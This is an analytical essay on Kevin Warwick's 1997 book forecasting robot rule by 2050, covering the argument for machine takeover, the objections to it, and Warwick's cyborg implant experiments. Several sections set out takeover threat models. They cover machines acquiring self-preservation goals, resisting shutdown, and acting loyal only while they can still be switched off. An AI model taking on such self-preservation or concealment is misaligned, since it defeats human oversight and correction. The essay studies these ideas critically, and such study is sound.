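# Kevin Warwick's "March of the Machines" and its forecast of robot rule by 2050

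## The book and its picture of the year 2050

*March of the Machines* is a 1997 popular book about robots and artificial intelligence by Kevin Warwick, then professor of cybernetics at the University of Reading in England. He argued that machines would become more intelligent than people and then take control of the world. In the second chapter he imagined the year 2050 after this had happened, with machines working human labourers to death in camps. Novelists and film-makers had long told stories of machine takeover, in which machines make the decisions that shape the world and people cannot reverse the situation. Warwick, who worked in the field, presented it as a forecast, and the press took notice. According to Salon's *Professor cyborg*, no futurist was more likely to appear in British newspapers warning that computers might conquer the world.

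Warwick came to the subject as a control engineer. By his own account, recorded in *Professor Kevin Warwick* (Abram, 2019), he left school at sixteen for an apprenticeship with what is now British Telecom, took a degree in electrical engineering at Aston University in his twenties, and then did a doctorate at Imperial College London on using computers to control things such as heating systems and robots while keeping them stable. In 1988 he became a professor at Reading and head of its small cybernetics department, which had about seven academics and too few students.

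Cybernetics is the study of communication and control in humans, animals and machines. People who work in it tend to treat a person and a machine as parts of one system, and Warwick took from it a broad view of what counts as intelligent. He used "machine intelligence" to mean a kind of intelligence that need not resemble the human kind. He told Abram that a cow, a spider and a robot with a computer are each intelligent in a different way. If machine intelligence is a separate kind, a critic who points out that computers do not think or feel as we do has not yet given a reason why they could not outdo us.

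### Three editions

Century published Warwick's *March of the Machines* (1997) in hardback on 6 March of that year, with the subtitle *Why the New Race of Robots Will Rule the World*. Arrow published the paperback in September 1998 under a new title, *In the Mind of the Machine* (1998), with a milder subtitle about a "breakthrough in artificial intelligence". Alex Andrew (1999), in a review of the same title, described the paperback as a slightly revised version of the earlier book. The University of Illinois Press returned to the title *March of the Machines* for its 2004 edition but kept the milder subtitle.

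The publishers' descriptions changed too. The 1997 blurb said that robots with the brain power of a cat would arrive "soon", and that robots could be as intelligent as humans in ten years. A year and a half later, the blurb omitted both claims and said that the robots Warwick might soon build would be more intelligent than humans only "in some ways". Authors do not always write their own blurbs, so this is weak evidence that Warwick had changed his mind.

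"March of the Machines" makes its case in non-technical terms. Andrew, who was mostly sympathetic, found the book chatty and entertaining, free of mathematics and jargon, and given to "homespun philosophy". He also thought Warwick tended to promise revelations and then disappoint, as in the chapter that was supposed to deal with consciousness but contained little about it. The Illinois press called the book "part history of robotics and part futurism", which is fair, except that much of the history is Warwick's account of robots from his own laboratory.

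### The Seven Dwarfs

The best known of these robots were the Seven Dwarfs. In *Robot Teachers*, Goldbaum describes seeing one at work and compares it to a child's remote-control car. It had three wheels and measured about six inches by six. It sensed its surroundings only through four ultrasonic sensors, which measured its distance from nearby objects much as a bat does. The Reading team had programmed it with two rules, which they called instincts: it is good to go forward, and it is good to move away from objects.

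Those rules define what counts as doing well, and a dwarf learned by trial and error which movements to make and when. Nelson (1997), in *The rise of robo sapiens*, reported that the robots came to flock together and follow a leader. The Reading team added more features over several generations. According to Andrew, the dwarfs could look for a recharging station when they needed one, and later versions exchanged simple signals. Andrew also says the team set up a process, roughly like natural evolution, in which the robots' behaviour improved automatically from one generation to the next.

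People who watched the robots tended to see personalities in them. Tech Monitor, summarising Warwick's talk to the British Association for the Advancement of Science, reported that the dwarfs fled when a person moved towards them, travelled in file like ducks, and had their own characters, some of them "pretty obnoxious". Under the two rules, a robot for which moving away from objects counts as good will back off from an approaching person, and will look timid or wilful without having anything we would ordinarily call a temperament.

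In the dwarfs' most famous feat, one robot taught another across the Atlantic. According to Goldbaum, "Bashful" was in Reading and "Happy" was at the University at Buffalo, in New York State, inside a small enclosure with a cardboard wall. Each robot exchanged radio signals with a personal computer in its own laboratory, and the two computers passed the signals on over the internet. One robot was meant to teach the other to move around its enclosure without hitting anything, and then the two would swap roles. When Happy was the pupil, it first stood still while it received Bashful's signals. Then it moved erratically, but soon it was gliding across the floor and avoiding the wall. At one point it started bumping into the wall, perhaps because the floor was slippery or dust had built up on its wheels. Moments later it slowed down, which the engineers took as a sign that it was adapting what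 it had learned.

One robot had learned a skill from another without a person programming it in. The skill was only avoiding a cardboard wall, and a dwarf robot lost whatever it had learned from its partner when someone switched it off. Mohammed Safiuddin, the Buffalo professor who worked on the experiment, called the result "a very simple form of intelligence" and stressed that it had needed no extraordinary hardware or software. Warwick told Salon it was a "fairly simple demonstration" and laughed about its place in the *Guinness Book of World Records*. He cared that the robots learned and adapted rather than merely doing what somebody had programmed them to do.

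Andrew noted that Warwick acknowledged in the book an enormous gulf between the dwarfs and any machine that might challenge people. Andrew still saw some value in building the dwarfs. A researcher who simulates a robot on a computer can easily assume, without noticing, that floors are even and objects uniform, but will soon discover the mistake when working with a physical robot that gets dust on its wheels. Building the dwarfs helps very little in judging how far they are from a machine that could run a labour camp, so Warwick had to rely on argument and imagination for that part of the book.

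### Life under the machines

The fullest readable record of the second chapter is a set of extracts from the 1998 paperback, which Jim Fehlinger (1999) typed out for an online discussion in *Re: MEDIA: Professor cyborg*. Eliezer Yudkowsky, later a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, had said in that discussion that he would not fear the outcome if all humanity could face superhuman intelligence with Warwick's enthusiasm. Fehlinger replied "Hmm..." and posted the extracts.

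In the chapter the machines have evidently surpassed humans in most respects, but they keep many of them as general labourers for practical reasons. Humans can follow orders in a very limited vocabulary, although very slowly by the machines' standards, and they can cross rough terrain and climb into irregularly shaped places. Wheeled robots of the 1990s did the last two badly. Swain (1998), in *The latest in silicon implants*, described an example from Reading called Rogerr, a waist-high metal dome on wheels that was supposed to follow Warwick round a half-marathon. At the starting whistle it set off in the opposite direction, confused by infrared light from the sun, and fell over a kerb.

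In Warwick's 2050, the machines alter their human labourers to suit the work. They castrate the labourers to remove a sex drive that serves no purpose, and trim their brains to cut out anger, depression and abstract thought. The labourers live in "gulag-like camps" with very little artificial light and only enough heat to keep them alive.

The machines select labourers at birth and put them to work at the age of 12. Labourers work almost 16 hours a day, with short breaks for feeding, and return to the camp to sleep. They reach peak performance at about 18 and are usually worn out by 27 or 28, when the machines send them to the incinerator. A few strong ones last into their early thirties. The machines also incinerate any human who falls seriously ill, no longer serves a useful purpose, or does a job that a younger human could do much better.

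A few "wild humans" survive outside this system. Most spend much of their time underground because the machines occasionally spread poison gas over whole regions to kill any people there. Warwick called these operations "dehuman gassings".

Nearly every detail matches something people do to livestock or vermin, such as gelding them, selecting them at birth, slaughtering them once their upkeep costs more than they yield, or gassing their burrows. Warwick intended the parallel. He wrote that humans are "animals after all", and in 2050 the machines treat them much as people treat other animals. Andrew also read the chapter as a reversal of how people have exploited farm and draught animals, and mentioned a later chapter in which Warwick went further, suggesting that machines might hunt humans for sport or stage gladiatorial combats.

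### How firmly Warwick asserted it

The forecast combines three claims that are easy to confuse: that machines will become more intelligent than people, that they will then rule people, and that this will have happened by 2050. Someone could accept the first and doubt the second, or accept both and think 2050 is far too early or too late. Warwick was more confident in some of these claims than in others, and his confidence also varied with the year and the audience.

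Of his claims, Warwick was surest that machines would surpass us. In a newspaper article published on 7 March 1997, the day after the hardback came out, *Come in humans, your time is up* (1997), he called it "certain" that machines would go on becoming more intelligent. He said without qualification that they would reach a level comparable to ours in the "not too distant future" and later leave it far behind. He had been more careful eighteen months earlier. Connor (1995), in *Machines 'could take over planet'*, reported him telling the British Association that a more intelligent form of life was "possible" and that it would be crazy to rule it out. The abstract for his later talk to BCS Edinburgh (2001), a branch of the British Computer Society, describes the prospect as becoming "more and more certain", but the next sentence is a question about whether it is really likely.

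Warwick was just as blunt about machine rule in print. He wrote in the 1997 article that once machines reach our level, "we must be ready to face a life of slavery", with human farms and perhaps human pets. Swain quoted a passage from the book predicting that the human race "will see its domination come to an end" and will be "as outmoded as the dinosaurs". He tended to be more cautious in conversation. When Christopher, in *Kevin Warwick*, asked what evidence he had for people who doubted the theory, he answered that something more intelligent and more powerful than us would "most likely" be in the driving seat. *Slaves of the machines* (2000), a Times Higher Education review of his next book, reports that he still maintained that machine intelligence would soon outstrip us and make us its slaves unless we turned ourselves into part-machines.

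Andrew's reading is much gentler. He called the second chapter a "worst-case" scenario, and in his summary of the book, machines may very soon surpass human intelligence, which could end human dominance. Warwick's call for an international treaty to stop such machines from spreading supports this reading, since it suggests he thought the takeover could be prevented. But the passages that Fehlinger copied come from the same revised paperback that Andrew reviewed, and they contain no "might" or "could" about the takeover itself. Warwick wrote them in the present tense, as a report from 2050. It seems most likely that he meant the camps as a warning but left out the words that would have made this clear to readers.

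The date has the weakest support. The 1997 article does not mention 2050 or any other year. In the talk that Connor reported, Warwick said that a takeover could begin by the end of the twenty-first century, as much as fifty years after the camps in the book's second chapter are in full operation. Later versions of the 2050 claim are mostly secondhand. Marshall, introducing an interview for the trade magazine *Computing*, wrote that under Warwick's prediction humans "could be" at the mercy of computers by then. Colton (2000), in *Cyborg off his Christmas tree*, complained on behalf of the committee of Britain's largest AI society that Warwick had "often repeated" the claim that the children of the day would, in their fifties, be slaves of robots. That gives roughly the same date, stated as a fact, but Colton was trying to discredit Warwick, and his account is not the best evidence of Warwick's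 exact words.

The chapter's dates also make it hard to read as a considered forecast. If the machines choose their labourers at birth, a man sent to the incinerator in 2050 at the age of 28 was chosen in 2022, so the machines would have had to control human births by then. Warwick probably never worked this out, which is a reason to treat the details of the camps as illustration and test his two broader claims instead.

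## The argument that machines would take control, and the objections

Warwick never set out his case as a numbered argument, but his newspaper article of March 1997, his interviews and the reviews of the book all point to the same chain of reasoning. It has five premises:

1. Humans dominate the earth because they are its most intelligent species.
2. Machines can become more intelligent than humans.
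3. Commercial and military rivalry will lead people to hand control to machines, and some of those machines will acquire a self-preservation goal, an aim of continuing to exist and operate.
4. People will be unable to switch the machines off, because they will depend on them.
5. Machines in control will treat humans as humans treat other animals.

The first four are meant to show that machines would take control. The fifth is needed only to argue from that to the labour camps of the 2050 scenario.

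### 1. Humans dominate because they are the most intelligent

Warwick reached this premise by elimination. In the 1997 article, he wrote that many animals are stronger or faster than we are, so our position must rest on intelligence. That leaves out hands, numbers and the habit of working together in large groups. He also wrote in the article that if a superhuman with 1,000 times normal brain power were born, we could probably put it in concrete boots, drop it in the Thames at night and sleep soundly. He meant to show that we need not fear a biological rival, but the example is awkward for his premise. In it, ordinary people defeat an intelligence far above their own because they already have control and it is alone.

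Warwick told Christopher that humans dominate through intelligence "coupled with the power to do something about it". This is much easier to believe than the claim that intelligence alone is enough, but it also required him to explain how machines would get that power.

It is harder to say what Warwick meant by intelligence. Don Braben, reviewing the book in *New Scientist* in May 1997, complained that Warwick never clearly defined the concept, although his whole thesis depended on it. Andrew did find a working definition, but a nearly circular one, because for most of the book Warwick equated intelligence with the power to dominate. Warwick did not use this definition consistently. He plainly had something other than domination in mind when he took encouragement from the lifelike behaviour of the Seven Dwarfs.

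IBM built the chess computer Deep Blue to play Garry Kasparov, the world champion, who beat it in 1996 and lost to it in 1997. If intelligence means skill at a demanding mental task, then by 1997 Deep Blue had a fair claim to be more intelligent than the best human player. Yet its skill gave it no power to rule, and neither had Kasparov's. As Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) remark in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, even the cleverest chess program could not find its way to city hall.

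If intelligence means the power to dominate, the first premise, that humans dominate because they are intelligent, is true by definition. But the second premise, that machines can become more intelligent than humans, then means that machines can gain the power to dominate us, which is most of what Warwick set out to prove. Deep Blue's chess, fast arithmetic and large memories are not evidence for that. The argument seems to work only if "intelligent" means "able to dominate" in the first premise and "skilled" in the second.

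Warwick offered a different definition in his next book, *QI: The Quest for Intelligence* (2000). According to Times Higher Education, he conceded that there was no commonly accepted definition, called intelligence "a complex multi-dimensional facility" rather than a single number, and proposed a "hypersphere" test that people could tailor to their own specifications. This is a more sensible view of intelligence, but it makes his argument harder to state. If people can choose how much each dimension counts, whether a machine is more intelligent than humans depends on whose test is used. Warwick could not appeal to IQ scores either, since he dismissed IQ tests in the same book as little more than culturally conditioned quizzes.

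Chilson and Schwitzgebel defend a similar view in more detail. They hold that a system has general intelligence to the extent that it can use information to reach many goals in many settings. There are a great many possible goals and settings, and no neutral way to weight them, so the same machine could score very differently under two equally plausible scoring systems.

A machine could still be dangerous if it were very bad at many things but better than us at planning, persuasion and weapons design, the abilities that matter most in a struggle for control. Warwick would have done better to ask which abilities give one group power over another than to rank species.

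### 2. Machines can become more intelligent than humans

Warwick told Salon that computers already surpassed people in speed, memory, mathematics and logic, and that machines could sense ultrasound, infrared, ultraviolet, X-rays and gamma rays. Warwick (2013), in *The disappearing human–machine divide*, added that computers can deal with hundreds of dimensions while people picture three, and that human speech is a slow and error-prone way to send a signal from one brain to another. Machines can also spread their intelligence over a network, and their owners can keep adding hardware, whereas the skull limits the size of a brain. As a small example, Kasparov recalls in *The Chess Master and the Computer* that he narrowly beat Deep Blue in their first match and that IBM doubled the machine's processing power before the second.

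Extra speed and memory improve abilities that a machine already has. Doubling Deep Blue's processing power helped because the program could already play chess, but no increase in power would have taught it to negotiate. Extra senses are even weaker evidence, since an infrared camera doesn't make a machine intelligent. Warwick asked Salon in what ways the human brain was going to remain ahead. That is a good question, but he was asking his opponents to prove that machines would fall short before he had shown how they would succeed.

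Andrew replied that Warwick underestimated how much more adaptable living things were than any machine had yet proved to be. Machines could learn, and programmers had made impressive claims for simulated evolution, but Andrew doubted that we could learn much about real-world evolution from such simplified environments. His argument was a good reason to doubt, in 1999, that machines were about to overtake us, but it didn't show that they never could.

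Roger Penrose, the Oxford mathematical physicist, did claim to have such a reason. Bishop, a former colleague of Warwick's at Reading, sets it out while answering Warwick in *The Singularity, or How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Love AI*. The argument starts from a theorem of Kurt Gödel, which shows that for any consistent set of formal rules that can prove basic facts of arithmetic, and that a computer could in principle follow, there is a true statement of arithmetic the rules cannot prove. Penrose argued that a human mathematician can nevertheless see that the statement is true, so human insight must involve something no computer program can do. The usual objection is that the mathematician first has to know that the rules are consistent, and she may have no way to find out if they are complicated enough to describe a human mind.

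Bishop also relies on the philosopher John Searle's Chinese room argument. Searle imagined holding a conversation in Chinese by following written instructions for manipulating the symbols, without understanding a word of the language. He argued that a computer running a program would understand no more than he did.

When Christopher asked Warwick about "uncomputable ingredients" in consciousness, he replied that he was "a very practical guy", that the brain was a complex network of cells with "nothing magic about it", and that he did not really believe in uncomputable elements. He stated his belief but did not show where Penrose went wrong. In his 2013 article, he argued more ingeniously that if consciousness emerges whenever enough human neurons are densely connected, then a robot controlled by a culture of human neurons could be conscious too. This may be true, but it does not show that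 a silicon computer could be conscious.

Warwick's idea that machine intelligence is a separate kind gave him a better answer, that a machine without human consciousness could still be more intelligent than humans. Searle's thought experiment does not refute this, because the person in the room gives good answers in Chinese without understanding the language. Likewise, a missile can hit its target without understanding anything. Penrose's argument is harder to dismiss because it is about ability, but even if he is right, a machine that misses certain truths of arithmetic might still plan better than a general.

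The committee of Britain's largest AI society rejected both men's predictions. Colton, writing for the committee, called them "computologers", meaning that they were to computer science what astrologers are to astronomy. He accused Penrose of relying on ill-defined words such as "creativity" and "understanding". Braben made much the same complaint about Warwick's use of "intelligence".

Warwick also damaged his case by the way he wrote about machines. He said in the book that Deep Blue had let Kasparov win the 1996 match after showing him in the first game who was really the better player. John Durant, reviewing the book in the *New Statesman* in April 1997, objected that it contained "rather a lot of this sort of thing" and that he could not tell how seriously Warwick meant it. Kasparov's play is enough to explain the result. According to *Kasparov versus Deep Blue* (1997), he lost the first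 game, studied how the program played, found weaknesses, and then won three of the remaining five games and drew the other two.

To throw a match on purpose, a program would need some representation of its opponent and some reason to lose. Bryson and Kime point out in *Just an Artifact* that Deep Blue had no representation of power or human society, except possibly in the numerical values of the pieces and positions. They think people make this mistake because we desire power ourselves and assume that any other intelligent system must do too. Warwick may well have been joking. But the rest of his argument depends on machines having aims of their own, and a writer who attributes pride to a chess program is not a reliable judge of which machines have them.

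### 3. Rivalry will hand machines control

Warwick told Salon that people would be "crazy and stupid" to let machines influence the way the world runs. His argument depends on people doing so anyway, which he attributes to rivalry. He told Christopher that the dangers lay in commercial, military "and hence political" uses. Among commercial uses, Andrew singles out computer networks that trade directly on the stock market, pursuing a goal without human checks for the sake of speed. A firm that made a person approve every trade would lose money to less cautious competitors.

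The military example in the 1997 article is the most carefully worked out part of Warwick's case. He imagined a defence system, which he suggested calling a "Laser Curtain", that answers an attack by launching missiles or pilotless fighter planes without any human action. If its builders then make it intelligent, it may decide to fire before the enemy does. That is more likely if the enemy has a similar system, because the side that waits may be destroyed. The more intelligent system wins, and humans are "the pawns". This can happen without either government wanting a war, if each thinks that a human decision would come too late.

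Bishop rejects most of what Warwick says about superhuman machines, but he shares this worry. He describes how two automated sellers on Amazon kept raising their prices in response to each other in April 2011, until a book about flies cost more than 23 million dollars. He fears that armed robots on the border between North and South Korea could escalate a minor incursion in a similar way, perhaps as far as a nuclear confrontation. Bishop calls this danger "Artificial Stupidity". His argument supports Warwick's claim that people will give up control, but it also shows that machines need not be intelligent to cause a catastrophe, and that a war they started by accident would leave neither humans nor machines in charge.

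To rule, machines would need a lasting aim, and Warwick thought the crucial one was self-preservation. People might build it in, or it might evolve. If machines can modify themselves, some may change in ways that make them resist being turned off, and those will be the ones still running later. This could happen without anyone intending it, just as rabbits evolved to run from foxes.

Andrew gives cruise missiles as an example of machines likely to have a built-in regard for their own survival. Although a cruise missile is designed to explode at its target, it has to get there first, so its designers have good reason to make it avoid being shot down. Almost any goal gives a machine a reason to keep working until it has achieved that goal, so self-preservation could arise as a means to an end even in a machine whose designers never thought about it.

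Several critics denied that machines would have aims of their own. Durant wrote that computers were "expressions of our power" rather than threats: "we use the machines; they don't use us." V. I. Medvedev and A. A. Aldasheva, who discussed the book in *Human Physiology* in 2000, called machines "man-made human organs" that extend what people can already do. Bishop asked why a robot that cannot form its own goals would set out to subjugate mankind, unless an engineer had programmed it to.

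This was a fair description of the machines of the 1990s, but it proves less than the critics supposed. Bryson and Kime, who are just as sceptical of fears like Warwick's, mention internet worms, which are programs that copy themselves from computer to computer. Some worms have disabled computers around the world by taking up all their processing time, and this can happen without anyone intending it. Bryson and Kime are right that a worm no more intends to out-compete other programs than a bomb intends to destroy a city, but the worm does the same damage without intent.

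A machine might not need great intelligence to be dangerous in this way. Hossaini, in *Modelling the Threat from AI*, argues that the more plausible and nearer threat is a digital system that maintains itself as living organisms do, and that it could arise independently of high intelligence. He contrasts such a system with current ones, which pursue only the goals people assign to them. If Hossaini is right, Warwick was right to write about self-preservation but focused too much on intelligence.

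### 4. We could not switch them off

Warwick expected readers to object that we can always switch a machine off. He answered that switching off military machines would leave our side defenceless. He argued that the internet was already too big to switch off and that we were too dependent on it. As we gave it more intelligence, he wrote, we would "ultimately lose control altogether".

Warwick's examples mainly show that people would be unwilling to accept the consequences of switching machines off, not that they would be unable to do it. People would surely accept the collapse of banking and trade if the alternative were being sent to the incinerator. But they would have to recognise the danger early, while the machines were still useful and apparently harmless and switching them off looked like a waste of money. Andrew, writing a year before the date change of 2000, gave the "millennium bug"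 as an example of how people come to depend on apparently reliable machines and then discover a fault that nobody foresaw.

Andrew's main reply was that Warwick had compared the wrong things. A single brain may be no match for an expanding network of machines, but the real contest would be between "a breakaway machine faction" and human brains working with "loyal or enslaved machines". He found takeover rather less likely on that comparison. Medvedev and Aldasheva also said that people could use other machines against the rebels. Bishop goes further and says that a human mind working with an AI will always be more powerful than the same AI alone.

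This is a strong objection to Warwick's picture of 2050, in which "the machines" act as a single bloc. He gives little reason to expect them to do so, and in his own military example they fight each other on behalf of rival countries.

But the reply assumes that the loyal machines would stay loyal. The others can help us if one machine rebels because of a fault peculiar to it, but if the cause is its design, every machine of the same design may rebel too, perhaps at the same moment. Medvedev and Aldasheva thought that people would program machines to share human goals, and that the few that went wrong would be no worse than human maniacs. But a machine, unlike a maniac, could make thousands of copies of itself. "Enslaved" machines are an even more doubtful help, because a slave's own aims differ from his master's, which makes it risky to arm slaves to put down a revolt.

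We would also have to know which machines were loyal. A machine that aimed to preserve itself and understood its situation well enough would have good reason to behave well for as long as people could switch it off, so its past good behaviour would be very weak evidence of loyalty. Even if the machines we trusted were loyal and won, people's safety would depend on machines powerful enough to defeat the rebels, and people would have to hope that these machines never changed. Andrew and the others do not explain how we would make or recognise such allies, which is the hardest part on Warwick's premises, though they may be right that we would have them.

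### 5. They would treat us as we treat animals

Warwick ends his argument with an analogy. He wrote in *QI* that humans have "lived by the sword" with other creatures and so would die by it at the hands of robots.

The programmer Hal Finney objected to this in October 1999, in a reply to Fehlinger, who had just posted the extracts describing the camps. Finney wrote that the scenario was possible but smacked of racism. He argued that humans had run forced-labour camps and exterminated other people many times, and that nothing suggested machines would be more prone to villainy. A human dictatorship could treat its victims just as Warwick describes, and people might equally well keep intelligent machines as slaves and destroy them when they wore out. Finney asked his readers to replace "machines" with the name of any ethnic group and see how irresponsible the forecast then sounded.

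He was right that Warwick gave no evidence that machines would be cruel, but the analogy does not depend on cruelty. A farmer who sends an old cow to slaughter may be fond of it, but he gives its interests too little weight to change his plans. The extracts that Fehlinger copied fit this reading, since the machines keep humans "for their usefulness" and remove the rest. The hunts and gladiatorial combats in Warwick's later chapter do not fit it, because they would require machines to enjoy a chase or a spectacle as people do, and Warwick insisted elsewhere that machines would have emotions of their own kind. Andrew pointed out a similar inconsistency when Warwick listed music among the things machines might create, as though they would share our taste.

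Indifference alone would still not give machines a reason to keep humans in labour camps. Farmers keep cattle because they want milk and meat, so Warwick had to find something that machines would want from us, and he chose labour on rough ground and in awkward spaces. Yet he describes machines that can surpass human intelligence, expand almost without limit and perform brain surgery on a whole workforce, and it is hard to believe that they could not build a robot that climbs. A human labourer takes 12 years to raise, needs food, warmth and sleep, and in Warwick's own account wears out after about 15 years of work. Human labour might be worth having for a short time after a takeover, when there were billions of people and few good climbing robots. After that the camps would waste resources, just as keeping large numbers of draught horses mostly stopped being worthwhile once people had tractors.

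If the comparison with animals holds, the more likely danger is that machines would treat us as people treat wild animals whose land they want. Andrew touched on this when he wondered whether machines, after a takeover, would restore the natural systems that keep the earth habitable or replace them with tiny self-replicating machines. Machines that replaced those systems would have no use for human labourers and would not need to hate people to harm them.

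Warwick's case for machine takeover therefore rests mainly on the third and fourth premises: that rivalry leads people to give machines control, that some of these machines come to preserve themselves, and that people cannot then take control back. The second premise also matters, but in a narrower form, since machines would need to beat us only at the things that decide who stays in control. The argument would lose little without the claim that humans rule because they are the most intelligent species. The comparison with animals matters only to what happens after a takeover, and it gives little support to the forecast of camps.

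## Warwick's remedies: a treaty and joining humans to machines

Warwick's first proposed remedy was a treaty. According to the publisher of his 1997 hardback, he saw an "urgent need for an anti-proliferation treaty" to prevent a takeover, and the publisher of the 1998 paperback, *In the Mind of the Machine*, repeated the phrase. Neither publisher said what the treaty would ban, who would sign it or how anyone would check compliance.

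The name recalls the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, under which most countries agreed not to acquire nuclear weapons and to let inspectors check their nuclear materials. A treaty is in some ways the right remedy for the danger Warwick described. If countries give control to machines only because they fear their rivals will, they would all be better off agreeing not to. But each would need a way to check on the others, because a country that cheated would gain an advantage. Inspectors can look for uranium and the large plants that enrich it, but an intelligent defence system might look just like an ordinary one from the outside, since the difference would be in its software.

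The treaty would also have to separate permitted machines from forbidden ones, and Warwick had no settled definition of intelligence on which to base the distinction. A rule about what machines may control, such as a ban on their launching missiles without a human order, would be easier to write and would address the strongest example in his argument. A strict limit on intelligence might have restricted his own laboratory's work, since the publisher's blurb for the hardback both called for the treaty and promised robots with the brain power of a cat.

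Warwick seems to have done little to promote a treaty between governments. In the newspaper article that accompanied the book, he offered no remedy and advised readers to enjoy being top dog while it lasted. In April 1998 he introduced a discussion in London about how to stop machines enslaving humans. According to a summary reposted by the mailing-list user Spudboy100 (2002), the race to develop AI was "very difficult to halt". The organisers welcomed wild ideas, and participants suggested a peace treaty that would give the robots the moon, a James Bond-style team to destroy hostile robots, and zones free of computers. The published sample of their ideas includes no agreement between governments. By 2001 Warwick was promoting a different remedy, physically linking humans and machines. The abstract for his talk to BCS Edinburgh describes this as a way for humans to stay in control however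 intelligent machines become.

### The case for becoming a cyborg

A cyborg is part human and part machine, and Warwick used the word for a person whose nervous system is linked to a computer. Linking people to computers probably became one of his remedies after the book, or at least played little part in it. Neither publisher mentioned implants, and Andrew discussed how people might resist a takeover without mentioning them either. Warwick told Abram that in 1996 or 1997 he and his colleagues started arguing about putting a chip inside a person. So he had the idea around the time he published the book, but apparently as an experiment rather than a way to save humanity.

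Warwick gave the fullest early statement of the argument in *Cyborg 1.0*, an article for *Wired* magazine in February 2000. He argued that if intelligence decides who rules, and machines are going to have more of it than an unaided brain, then people who want to stay in charge must add machine intelligence to their own. A person with a direct link to a computer could use its memory and mathematical ability, perceive infrared or ultrasound, and exchange thoughts with other people without speaking. Without such links, he wrote, humans would become "second-class citizens". In his autobiography *I, Cyborg* (2004; first published in Britain in 2002), Warwick again presented technological upgrading as a way for people to avoid obsolescence.

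He was fairly modest about how long this would work. In the *Wired* article he offered humans "a chance to hang in there a bit longer" and wrote of buying time in an evolutionary process he called inevitable. He was much bolder when he told Abram that people who could think in a hundred dimensions, as he said computers do, might be able to travel across the universe. But a computer that works in a hundred dimensions is only keeping track of a hundred numbers at once, which doesn't create new directions for people to travel in.

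In his 1997 review, Durant asked why Warwick continued his research if he was right about the threat. Warwick came closest to answering two years later, when he told Salon that people had to connect machine intelligence to the human brain and that "It's a race against time." That is a reason to work on implants, but not to build robots that teach each other, which helped the machines if it affected the race at all. Warwick could have replied that the Seven Dwarfs were too simple to matter and that somebody else would have built them anyway. He might have been right, but he expected that same reasoning to lead rival companies and armies to disaster.

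### The chip in his arm, 1998

On 24 August 1998 Warwick's family doctor, George Boulos, made a hole in Warwick's upper left arm, inserted a glass capsule and closed the wound with two stitches. Warwick (2016), in *Transhumanism*, describes the capsule as 22 millimetres long and 4 millimetres across. It held a radio frequency identification chip and an antenna but no battery. When Warwick passed near a coil carrying an electric current, the antenna picked up enough power to transmit a number that identified him. The department's computer then opened a door, switched on the lights or greeted him. Swain reports that the capsule exploded when the team tried to sterilise it in boiling water and that acid did not work either, so Warwick heated it in an oven and took antibiotics. The capsule stayed in his arm for nine days.

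Colton and his AI society's committee objected that a badge on Warwick's shirt would have done the same job. Colton was right, and Warwick's own account supports him. Warwick told Abram that before anyone suggested an implant, the building's computer already monitored people as they passed through doorways, perhaps using a smartcard. The London Review of Books added that automatic doors are really useful only to somebody with severe disabilities, who could have the chip in a wheelchair. In *Wired*, Warwick said the aim was to find out whether information could pass to and from an implant. It could, but that is very little evidence that people can merge with machines.

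Warwick drew larger conclusions from how the implant felt. Within days he became attached to the computer, and he compared himself and it to Siamese twins. When Boulos took the capsule out, Warwick felt as though a friend had died. He told Salon that "linking your brain up like that" changes who you are. But the capsule was not linked to his brain. It lay between skin and muscle and transmitted a number. His feelings must have come from what the building did for him or from knowing that the chip was there, and a badge might have produced some of the same feelings.

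### The array in his nerve, 2002

The second implant did connect to his nervous system. The team had hoped to put all the electronics inside his arm, but the smallest version they could make was about the size of a cigarette packet, and the surgeon Ali Jamous refused to implant it. So the team put only the electrodes and their wires in the arm and the rest in a gauntlet that Warwick wore.

The electrodes came on a device from Utah that Warwick compared to a hairbrush. It had 100 spikes, each 1.5 millimetres long, on a square 4 millimetres wide. Warwick told Abram that researchers had used the device only in the nerves of chickens, and that he had to sign a note saying his team would not use it in humans. On 14 March 2002 surgeons in Oxford spent two hours implanting it in the median nerve of his left arm, which runs down to the hand.

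The team could use 25 of the 100 electrodes at any one time. *The Bionic Connection* (Selim and Drinkell, 2002) gives a slightly different figure, 22 wires running under the skin from the array. The median nerve has many thousands of fibres, so even if each electrode had picked out a single fibre, the computer would have received well under one per cent of the nerve's traffic. The array was also connected to a nerve in the arm rather than to the brain.

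The implant study was meant to test whether the array was useful, compatible with the body and workable long term in a healthy volunteer, and whether he could perceive signals sent into the nerve, a much narrower aim than saving humanity (Warwick, Gasson and colleagues, *The application of implant technology for cybernetic systems*, *Archives of Neurology*, 2003). *Practical Interface Experiments with Implant Technology*, by Warwick and Gasson, describes a study that lasted more than three months. Warwick had no infection and noticed no loss of feeling or movement in his hand. Surgeons eventually removed the implant because the connection through his skin was wearing out.

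In one experiment Warwick wore a blindfold and received pulses of current from an ultrasonic sensor. The pulses came faster as an object approached. He told Bright, in *Cyborgs and I*, that he needed several weeks to learn to recognise them. After that he could tell when something was there and notice very small movements, but he could not judge exact distances. This experiment is the best evidence for his view that people can acquire new senses, and it seems to be the only one that gave him information about his surroundings that his own senses could not supply.

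He also controlled a robot hand in Reading from Columbia University in New York. When he moved his own hand, computers picked up the signals in his nerve and sent them over the internet to the robot. Sensors in its fingertips sent back pulses that came faster the harder it gripped, so he could hold an object without squeezing too hard. He needed 12 days of practice to achieve a normal grip.

Warwick drove a wheelchair in a simpler way. A program stepped through the possible actions, and he used a nerve signal to stop it at the one he wanted, which a single push-button could also have done.

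The experiment Warwick valued most took place on 10 June 2002, after Boulos had put two electrodes into a nerve in the arm of Warwick's wife, Irena. Warwick felt a pulse each time she closed her hand. It reminded him of Alexander Graham Bell's first telephone call, and he expected talk of a Nobel Prize. A writer in the London Review of Books responded that Adam and Eve, by holding hands, had been the first married couple to communicate between nervous systems.

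Two years earlier, Warwick had written in *Wired* that he planned to record signals of happiness, pain and drunkenness and play them back into his arm, and to send emotions to Irena. The list of results he published in 2016 includes none of this. Eight days after the operation, New Scientist's *Nerve implant experiment "a gimmick"* (2002) quoted an expert who said the experiment was "not going to contribute anything to neuroscience". That was harsh, given that the experiments had not really begun, but the results were much closer to a new kind of telegraph than to a shared mind.

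### Faster control or greater intelligence

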